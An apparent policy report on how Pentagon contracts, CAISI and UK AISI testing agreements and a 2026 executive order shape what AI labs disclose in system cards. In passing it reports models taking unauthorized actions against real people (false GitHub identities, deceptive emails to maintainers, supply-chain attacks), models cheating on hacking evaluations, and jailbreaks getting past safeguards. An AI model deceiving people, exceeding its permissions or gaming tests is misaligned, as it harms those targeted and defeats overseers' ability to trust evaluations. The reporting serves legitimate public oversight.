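The best-known AI agreements may not contain that clause. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes, which it often buys through agreements called "other transactions". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* explains that other transactions need not follow the standard contracting rules and that almost all their terms are negotiable, including rights to data. The Pentagon signed about 1,700 of them in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. In 2025, Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software.

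The parties can still copy a standard clause into such an agreement. *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, a list of imported clauses from the defense manufacturer Textron Systems, includes the disclosure clause with "contract" changed to "agreement". This shows that the Pentagon sometimes carries the restriction over, but not that it did so with the AI labs.

Other transactions are also harder for the public to follow. The Pentagon sends Congress a list of them each year but doesn't publish it, and they don't appear in USAspending, the public database of government contracts. Federal law also limits what people can obtain under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records and sue for them. The Pentagon can withhold a company's proposal for such an agreement, along with business plans and technical information the company submitted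 in confidence, for five years after receiving them. A lab's unpublished test results could qualify as technical information, but the lab would remain free to publish them itself.

The public record confirms some of these restrictions for AI labs. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, records that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, the government approved Claude for systems that handle CUI. Anthropic therefore has the duties of a cleared company, and its model is allowed to process protected information. Neither fact shows that the government has labeled any of Anthropic's own test results as protected. Defense contracts usually include the disclosure clause, but it doesn't appear in the published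 accounts of the AI agreements.

### What the labs agreed to tell the Pentagon

In September 2026, the news site The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of documents about the four July 2025 agreements, each worth up to $200 million. It had sued for the documents under FOIA with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages.

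According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four agreements have a two-way "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give the labs data for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its operations and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs agreed to comment on those plans and to brief the Pentagon on "frontier AI model performance" and on where the technology is heading. They would also send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. Google was to report on how America's adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified sessions.

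The labs also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of models that did not exist yet. According to the agreements, this would help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". For example, a lab might warn the Pentagon that its next model will probably be able to attack power plant control systems, months before the public could read about that capability in a system card. Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of Anthropic's nuclear classifier, objected that labs have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

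The terms The Intercept describes don't forbid a lab from publishing what it tells the Pentagon. But a lab can be franker in a briefing than in a system card, because competitors and customers won't hear it, and officials who have already been warned have less reason to press for publication. The agreements show what the labs promised to deliver but not what any lab has forecast, so outsiders can't compare the briefings with the system cards.

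Later versions of the agreements added new deliverables, the items a contractor must supply, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement has a fully redacted section called "System Oversight." It might describe how OpenAI can check on its models inside classified networks, or how the Pentagon supervises OpenAI's engineers, who can be sent to combat commands under the same amendment. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which might include one.

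### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, numbered P00003, required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". It defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request. That phrase led to a dispute over what OpenAI had signed.

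The Intercept had reason to think this was the final text. It had asked only for executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case confirmed to The Intercept, when asked, that this was the signed version.

Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later told the reporters that the document was not the final version. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". By his account, the Pentagon proposed the language, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower than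 OpenAI's because it doesn't rule out that the phrase was in a contract the two sides later amended.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since negotiators exchange many drafts and a records office could easily release the wrong one. But the Pentagon promised to supply the correct document and gave no date. The February 27 version keeps the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but all the text under it is redacted. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the one-sentence final definition of a Mission Model. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, a separate case that it discloses in its articles.)

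The definition matters for public disclosure as well as for military policy. OpenAI's public system cards describe how often its commercial models refuse dangerous requests. If the military's version refuses much less often, those figures would mislead anyone who assumed they applied to it.

### Models that only the government uses

Anthropic has supplied national security agencies with a separate line of models, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. According to the district court's ruling, the commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The ruling also describes a looser usage policy for Claude Gov, allowing work such as offensive hacking and analyzing foreign intelligence.

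Before the military uses a new Claude model, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise this testing and only responds to requests and feedback. The ruling does not mention a public system card for Claude Gov, but the dispute was over a supply-chain label, so the judge had little reason to discuss one.

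Readers could learn much of what they would want to know from a system card for the closest commercial model. Anthropic's weapons tests on versions trained without refusals also give a rough idea of what a more permissive government model could do. The tests are less informative about how such a model behaves in practice, such as how often it picks out the wrong building in an aerial photograph or follows an order it should question.

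A lab may not know how the military uses its model. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude and can't change or shut down a model after delivering it. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike on the first day of the Iran war, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept. A finding about a government model may therefore be missing from the public record because the Pentagon never told the lab about it, rather than because the lab hid it.

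### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

Anthropic based its refusal partly on what it knew about its model. In private emails, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude's training and testing did not support either use. He wrote in January 2026 that the limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also made the case publicly in a January essay and a February *New York Times* interview. On February 26, he said in a public statement that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can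 safely and reliably do".

Two days before that statement, Hegseth told Anthropic that if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by February 27, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits. According to an Anthropic executive who was at the meeting, and whose account the government did not dispute, he also said that the Pentagon had other vendors who "have never raised" such concerns. Those vendors may have found no problem in their tests, thought the decision belonged to the customer, or had the same doubts and kept quiet.

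On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal designation on March 3 relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and that the company had used the talks for public relations and acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

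The government had used two statutes to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26. She wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that punishing Anthropic for drawing public scrutiny to the government's position in the talks was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On August 27, she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She pointed out that the same usage limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude, and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government had also stopped defending its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military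 use.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the opposite view of the other designation, upholding it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this view, Anthropic received the label because of the terms it refused, not because of what it said. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) makes this point in its title.

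Neither case is clearly over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the Washington case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, and the Associated Press expected it to fight her August ruling too (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). Michael insisted that the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

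If Lin is right, the government punished a lab for publicly discussing what its model should not do, and other labs have reason to keep such views to themselves. The Washington ruling is less threatening to a lab that only publishes, but it still gives the lab a reason to be careful about what it finds. A lab that reports that its model is unreliable for some military task will find it awkward to sell the model for that task, and if it refuses to sell it, the Pentagon may exclude the lab.

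### How the quarrel made the terms public

The dispute also revealed far more about these agreements than the Pentagon and the labs had volunteered. Their 2025 announcements contained little beyond general statements about innovation. By the end of August 2026, the public could read the disputed terms, excerpts from the negotiators' emails, and a description of how the Pentagon tests Claude, because Anthropic had gone to court.

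OpenAI also published part of its contract. It reached a deal for classified networks on February 27, hours after the government had acted against Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement reflected the company's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The next day, the company defended the deal in a blog post that quoted some of the contract. It soon had to backtrack on the wording, according to TechRadar's *These actions are unprecedented and unlawful*. Critics could object to specific phrases only because OpenAI had published them. But the company chose the excerpts, and The Intercept argues that the agreement ultimately allows any use the government considers legal.

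In May 2026, the Pentagon agreed with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its classified networks. Its statement described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that little else about the agreements had become public.

### Do contracts make labs withhold findings?

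A defense contract could lead a lab to withhold a finding from the public because the lab is legally required to stay silent, because it fears losing business, or because it tells the government privately and sees no need to tell anyone else. The evidence differs for each of these reasons.

The legal duties are fairly narrow. They cover classified information, work done for the government and, if the contract includes the disclosure clause, information about the contract itself. But most of what a system card reports comes from a lab's own tests of its commercial model. No lab is known to have cut a dangerous-capability finding because of a defense contract. This is weak evidence that none has, because readers could not recognize such a cut if the lab explained it only with a label as broad as Anthropic's "legal compliance".

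Fear of losing business could affect much more of what a lab publishes. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million to Anthropic over two years. But the company estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood, because its other customers included many defense contractors. More than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the designation. A lab with no Pentagon contract could lose money in the same way if its customers have Pentagon contracts.

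There is some evidence that this fear has spread. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among people who understand the technology. Trade groups for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment. These are predictions from people who wanted Anthropic to win, and none of them named a finding that a lab had suppressed. In their April 8 order, however, the Washington judges noted that Anthropic had not shown that its own speech was chilled during the case, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

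Anthropic's publications support the judges on that point. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview's hacking ability in detail, and in August it raised its public estimate of the risk from misaligned models. But it had lost the Pentagon's business by then, so it risked less by speaking. OpenAI, Google and xAI still have contracts to protect, so their behavior would be a better test.

The same episode suggests that private briefings don't always replace public disclosure. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before it let anyone outside the company use the model, then published its account. Officials got the information earlier, and perhaps in more detail, but the public still got a substantial version. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to advertise that model's abilities, and a lab would have no such reason to publish a forecast that its next model might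 deceive its operators.

A direct comparison of labs with and without contracts would help but is hard to make, because four leading American developers signed similar agreements in the same month, leaving few comparable labs without one. Their models also improved so much over the following year that any change in their system cards could have many causes.

Accounting researchers can study a much larger sample of ordinary companies. Delphine Samuels, for example, has studied how government procurement affects a firm's transparency. The effect could go either way. The government audits many of its suppliers' accounts, which could improve their records and make it easier for them to inform investors. But a firm whose main customer already gets private reports may have less reason to publish. Transparency in this field mostly means telling investors about a company's finances, and a firm could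 publish excellent earnings forecasts without disclosing that a product is dangerous. Even a clear result would therefore be a poor guide to what AI labs do with their test results.

Labs could negotiate with the Pentagon for the right to state in a system card that a government contract had limited the card's contents, much as METR could disclose Anthropic's redactions. The statement would reveal nothing about the military's work, and if it became standard, readers could begin to draw conclusions from its absence.

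## Government model tests and who may publish the results

When a lab lets the government test its model, the testers may work with a version without safeguards and may know of threats that the lab has never heard of. They could therefore tell the public some of what a system card leaves out. In late 2024, American testers published reports on two American models. Since then, they have published assessments only of Chinese models.

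### How a testing agreement works

CAISI, the main American tester, relies on voluntary agreements with labs. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how such agreements work.

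A lab can give CAISI access to a model before release, often to a version with weakened safeguards or none. Testers from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. The agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. The lab can use the findings to improve the model or its safeguards, and CAISI can continue testing after the release.

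NIST's announcement does not specify whether CAISI may publish the results without the lab's consent, or whether the lab may publish what the testers told it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Some confidentiality is unavoidable. Testers of unreleased models learn trade secrets, and few labs would volunteer a model if the details might reach a competitor. If the testers use classified material, the result may also be classified, and then the lab couldn't publish it. But when an agreement doesn't require publication, staying silent is easiest for both sides, for reasons unrelated to national security. CAISI needs labs to keep volunteering their models, and a lab may not want an unflattering government report in the week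 of a launch.

### From joint reports to a missing web page

The early agreements did not prevent publication. UK AISI lists two joint reports with its American counterpart on tests they ran before the models were released. One, from November 19, 2024, covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other, from December 18, covers OpenAI's o1.

NIST's list of CAISI's updates includes no later assessment devoted to a named American model. Yet by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that labs had not released. It had therefore tested far more than it had published well before the events of that summer.

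Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and CAISI, removed its web page about the three new agreements. Visitors on May 11 saw the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page," and the link later led to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the change. The removal did not mean the government had canceled the program, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* pointed out. Someone may have reconsidered the publicity, or a web editor may have moved the page. The text of the announcement survives, so the removal concealed little.

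### What section 3 of the executive order provides

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, also set up another testing system. Section 3 of the White House's published text puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and requires them to consult the Commerce Department through NIST.

These agencies must build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how good AI models are at hacking. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The order gives no definition that would let an outsider work out which models qualify.

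The agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order doesn't define "appropriate", so a lab might never learn how its own model scored. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, on what this means for labs: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Section 3 also has no provision for informing the public.

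Readers of the order disagree about who controls the sharing. The phrase "as appropriate" precedes a provision that the NSA director shall make "such a determination". Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, takes this to mean that the director decides when to share the assessments. The more natural reading is that the director decides where the threshold lies or which models cross it, because the previous sentence uses "determine" in that sense. On that reading, the order doesn't name anyone to decide what a lab may be told.

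The agencies must also design a voluntary framework with the labs. A participating lab can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The lab and the government together choose these partners, which are organizations that get a model early, for example to protect critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day period, which Trump rejected because he feared it would slow American companies.

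The government's access is subject to "nondisclosure requirements", along with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The wording seems mainly to protect the lab by restraining officials, since the government is the one receiving something valuable. It doesn't bar a lab from publishing its own tests, but the details depend on the framework, and a lab could have agreed to further restrictions there.

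Suppose the NSA's benchmark shows that a model can shut down a regional power grid. The agency might not tell the lab. If it does, and the result is classified, the lab can't put it in a system card. If the lab's own tests produced a similar result, it may still publish that, but its engineers would then have to separate what they found from what officials told them, which cleared contractors already find difficult.

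The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license for releasing a model. A lab can therefore stay out of the framework. The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow.

### The reported order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the newspaper's account. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such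 as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

According to the same account, some officials believed the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. This suggests another possible motive, since an agency that lost a dispute over who should test models might have to stop publishing even if nobody thought its reports were dangerous.

In its response to the *Journal*, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

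CAISI published an assessment of a Chinese model on July 17, 38 days after the *Journal*'s report and two weeks before the framework was due. Officials therefore either lifted any pause early or never applied it to foreign models. The publication record fits both possibilities, because CAISI had not been publishing reports on American models before June either.

### The framework that only companies have read

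On August 4, White House officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The same day, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

Some of the framework's contents became public through people who had attended or heard about the briefing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, that are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials reportedly asked for models nearly ready to launch, not early versions. Several officials would review them together, with no single agency in charge.

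During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and the lab's own employees would have limited access. This could protect the model from theft, but if the limits are strict, they could also make it hard for the lab's researchers to continue testing the model for up to 30 days. A system card written at the end of the review might then rest on less evidence.

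Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power, used the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 to ask four agencies for the framework. It sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group wanted to know which companies were taking part, what they had agreed to and what legal authority the government was relying on. It argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

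The government soon released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus obtained from Protect Democracy. His post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) is subtitled "Very partly". On September 15, the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four kinds of document, including the text of the framework.

On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, refused to release any of the remaining records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the office refused despite an agreement in September. Whether the refusal broke that agreement depends on its terms. Agencies often agree to search for records by a certain date while keeping the right to claim that the records are legally exempt from release.

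The government did have to supply an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another is a draft of the executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are emails and a letter telling labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release.

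These descriptions date the first messages about trusted partners to June 25, so the government was clearing organizations for early access more than a month before it finished the framework. The partners came from confidential customer lists sent to the cyber director's office. A lab that wants an important customer to get its next model early therefore needs the cooperation of the same officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Nobody has shown that a lab changed a system card to keep those officials' goodwill.

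The government withheld the framework, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protected the text, and that the document was privileged. The security claim is plausible for any passage that reveals how the benchmark works or where the threshold lies, but less so for all seven pages, which presumably also cover matters such as who receives a model and how long they keep it. The privilege claim may also be weak if this is the document that officials went over with a group of companies four days later. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

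### Which countries' models CAISI writes about

CAISI has published three assessments of AI models since June 2026, all of Chinese models.

| Model | Developer | Country | Published | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | July 17, 2026 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | July 23, 2026 | CAISI and UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | September 17, 2026 | CAISI |

In the same period, the center's updates on NIST's website include no assessment of an American model. The center has continued to publish on other subjects, including methods for measuring whether AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

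American models appear in these reports for comparison. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. According to its summary, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models. CAISI also describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and possibly harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models.

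A government assessment of one model can reveal more serious capabilities in the models it is compared with. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which each model tried to take over a practice corporate network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most serious possible result was gaining the ability to run their own code on the target, which the leading models achieved for about 20 of the flaws and Kimi K3 for none.

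A reader worried about AI hacking should find the American figures more alarming, although the testers switched off those models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and the versions on sale have safeguards. The title and main findings are about a Chinese model that is well behind the leaders. The government used published evidence of how dangerous American models are to show how far behind a Chinese one is. This meets the definition of reframing, though the government may only have wanted to explain a new model's score.

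There are innocent reasons for CAISI to publish mainly on Chinese models. It can download a model with public weights and test it without promising the developer anything. Anyone else can do the same, so secrecy would achieve little. Anthropic's researchers published their own tests of GLM-5.3 twelve days after CAISI did, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but other researchers can check the results by repeating the tests.

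Public weights can't be the whole explanation, however. CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, before Moonshot had released the weights, which it planned to do by July 27. They had tested the model while Moonshot was hosting it, much as a customer would, and they acknowledged that this limited the number of tests. CAISI could assess a newly released American model in the same way. It would have to leave out anything it knew only through special access from the lab, and it might reasonably worry that the lab would not distinguish findings from ordinary access from those that relied on special access.

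CAISI's purpose may explain more. NIST says the agreements are partly meant to give the government a clear view of "the state of international AI competition". An agency with that task will naturally write about rivals. Its reports also help American companies by giving customers reasons to avoid Chinese products. The public therefore has a government check on what Chinese developers say about their models, but must rely on American labs themselves or private testers such as METR for most information about American models.

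### Britain kept publishing

UK AISI has written about American models by name throughout 2026. It published evaluations of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring. On September 28 it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than the company's earlier models had. (Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install.)

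Some of these findings were embarrassing for the institute as well as for the labs. In August, UK AISI disclosed 19 unauthorized actions by models that targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan. The models created false identities on the programming site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. The institute had given them internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. It still published a report, and followed it in October with an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

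The British reports weaken the argument that confidentiality rules out publication. The same American labs gave UK AISI their models voluntarily, and the institute still published serious criticisms. The two governments' agreements may have different terms, but labs are evidently willing to work with a tester that publishes.

These British reports cover risks such as a model deceiving strangers on its own initiative, which is dangerous even if no foreign government is involved. The US government's classified benchmark measures hacking ability, a concern for anyone worried about foreign enemies. A model could score the same on that benchmark whether or not it obeyed its testers. If the British reports stopped, the public might lose more information about loss of control than about misuse.

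### Washington asks to go first

Politico reported on September 24 that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg.

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. An American official also gave Politico a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

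The security argument has some merit. A model without safeguards can find flaws in American networks, and each additional organization that holds it is another place it could be stolen from. The institute's own tests had also just gone wrong on the open internet, although the official did not mention this. But Britain is a close intelligence partner, and its testers had already worked with CAISI on Kimi K3 in July. They can also find problems that American testers miss. A delay of a few days would do little harm, but a long one could let a model reach the public before the only government tester that regularly reports on such models had seen it.

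Anthropic appears to have complied. It didn't give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and it announced that only a set of American organizations could use the model. It said it was working with the government to extend access to international partners "as quickly as possible". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

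OpenAI's response is less clear. It declined to comment to Bloomberg, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that neither company answered its questions. On September 22, two days before the request became public, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The British report on GPT-6 Astra came out on September 28, so UK AISI had obtained that model. It may have received the model before the request or tested it after release.

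On October 11, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American labs could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). No published British finding is known to have disappeared because of the request. But the episode showed that an American office could interrupt a foreign government's tests with a request. Anthropic seems to have complied while it was suing the Pentagon.

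### A test report that politics stopped

Governments may also withhold test results for reasons other than security. In October 2024, NIST helped organize an exercise at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where participants spent two days trying to make AI systems misbehave. They found 139 new ways, including some that made the systems leak personal data. NIST never published the resulting report. *Wired* reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that the report was one of several AI documents NIST had held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

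To outsiders, that report looks much like a missing CAISI assessment of an American model, because in both cases a government body tested AI systems and the public did not get the results. But nobody claimed that publishing that report would help an enemy. Officials may withhold results because they worry about new leadership or about spies, and CAISI's staff have had reason to worry about both. The lack of public reports on American models therefore doesn't by itself prove that security concerns are responsible. The case for that explanation is stronger after June 2026, because the *Journal*'s sources linked the pause to fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

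### The objections

Some opposition to the secrecy has come from Trump's own party. On June 26, Senator Budd's office (2026) sent a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd agreed that models could create serious security problems and supported giving the NSA a large role. But he argued that CAISI should keep working and publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and the companies that build models.

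Budd's main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He praised the center for showing where Chinese models lag and for exposing security weaknesses that businesses should avoid. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after his letter, which gave him part of what he wanted, though the letter may not have prompted it. His argument about helping researchers applies equally to American models, but nothing changed for those.

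Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected to putting the work under security agencies, telling reporters that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, compared the August framework to a rulebook for protecting the public that only the companies may read. But a civilian agency would not guarantee openness, since CAISI is one and had stopped reporting on American models before the security agencies took over.

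Mingyan (Iris) Liu raises a more technical objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She points out that under the executive order, the NSA director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

Mistakes in such tests are common. UK AISI found in July that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, and that a model's measured ability rises when testers let it use more computing power. For example, if the classified benchmark has 50 tasks and a model must solve 30 to count as covered, a model that can cheat on ten might cross the threshold without being dangerous. A dangerous model might fall short if the testers stop it too early. UK AISI could warn others about these problems because it publishes its methods. The NSA may have found and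 fixed them too, but outsiders can't tell.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent research centers to check the standards. She suggests centers the government already funds, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they have secure buildings and cleared staff and don't need money from AI labs. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The extra check would take up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days, and the centers would not be independent of the government, because they would depend on the same department that contains the NSA.

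A cleared center could catch errors without the public hearing of them. For the public to benefit, the center would need permission to publish at least whether it agreed with the NSA's method. It could publish that without revealing the tasks, the threshold or any model's score.

Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners and to base them on what an organization does. A rule such as "operates a regional power grid" would reveal little to an attacker and would let a rejected company see why it was rejected. Public criteria would also leave officials less room to reward or punish labs through the labs' customer lists. Three weeks after her proposal, the cyber director's office withheld all 28 messages about trusted partners, saying the names came from confidential lists. That may justify withholding the names but not the criteria.

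## When a reported finding leads to a government restriction

In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models a day after Amazon told officials about a weakness in their safeguards. Other labs could see that their own models might be restricted if officials treated a finding as a security threat, which gave them a reason to keep similar findings to themselves. Yet that summer OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all published accounts of AI models attacking real targets during tests.

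### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic warned at launch that it was probably impossible to stop every attempt to jailbreak such models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would usually unlock only some of those.

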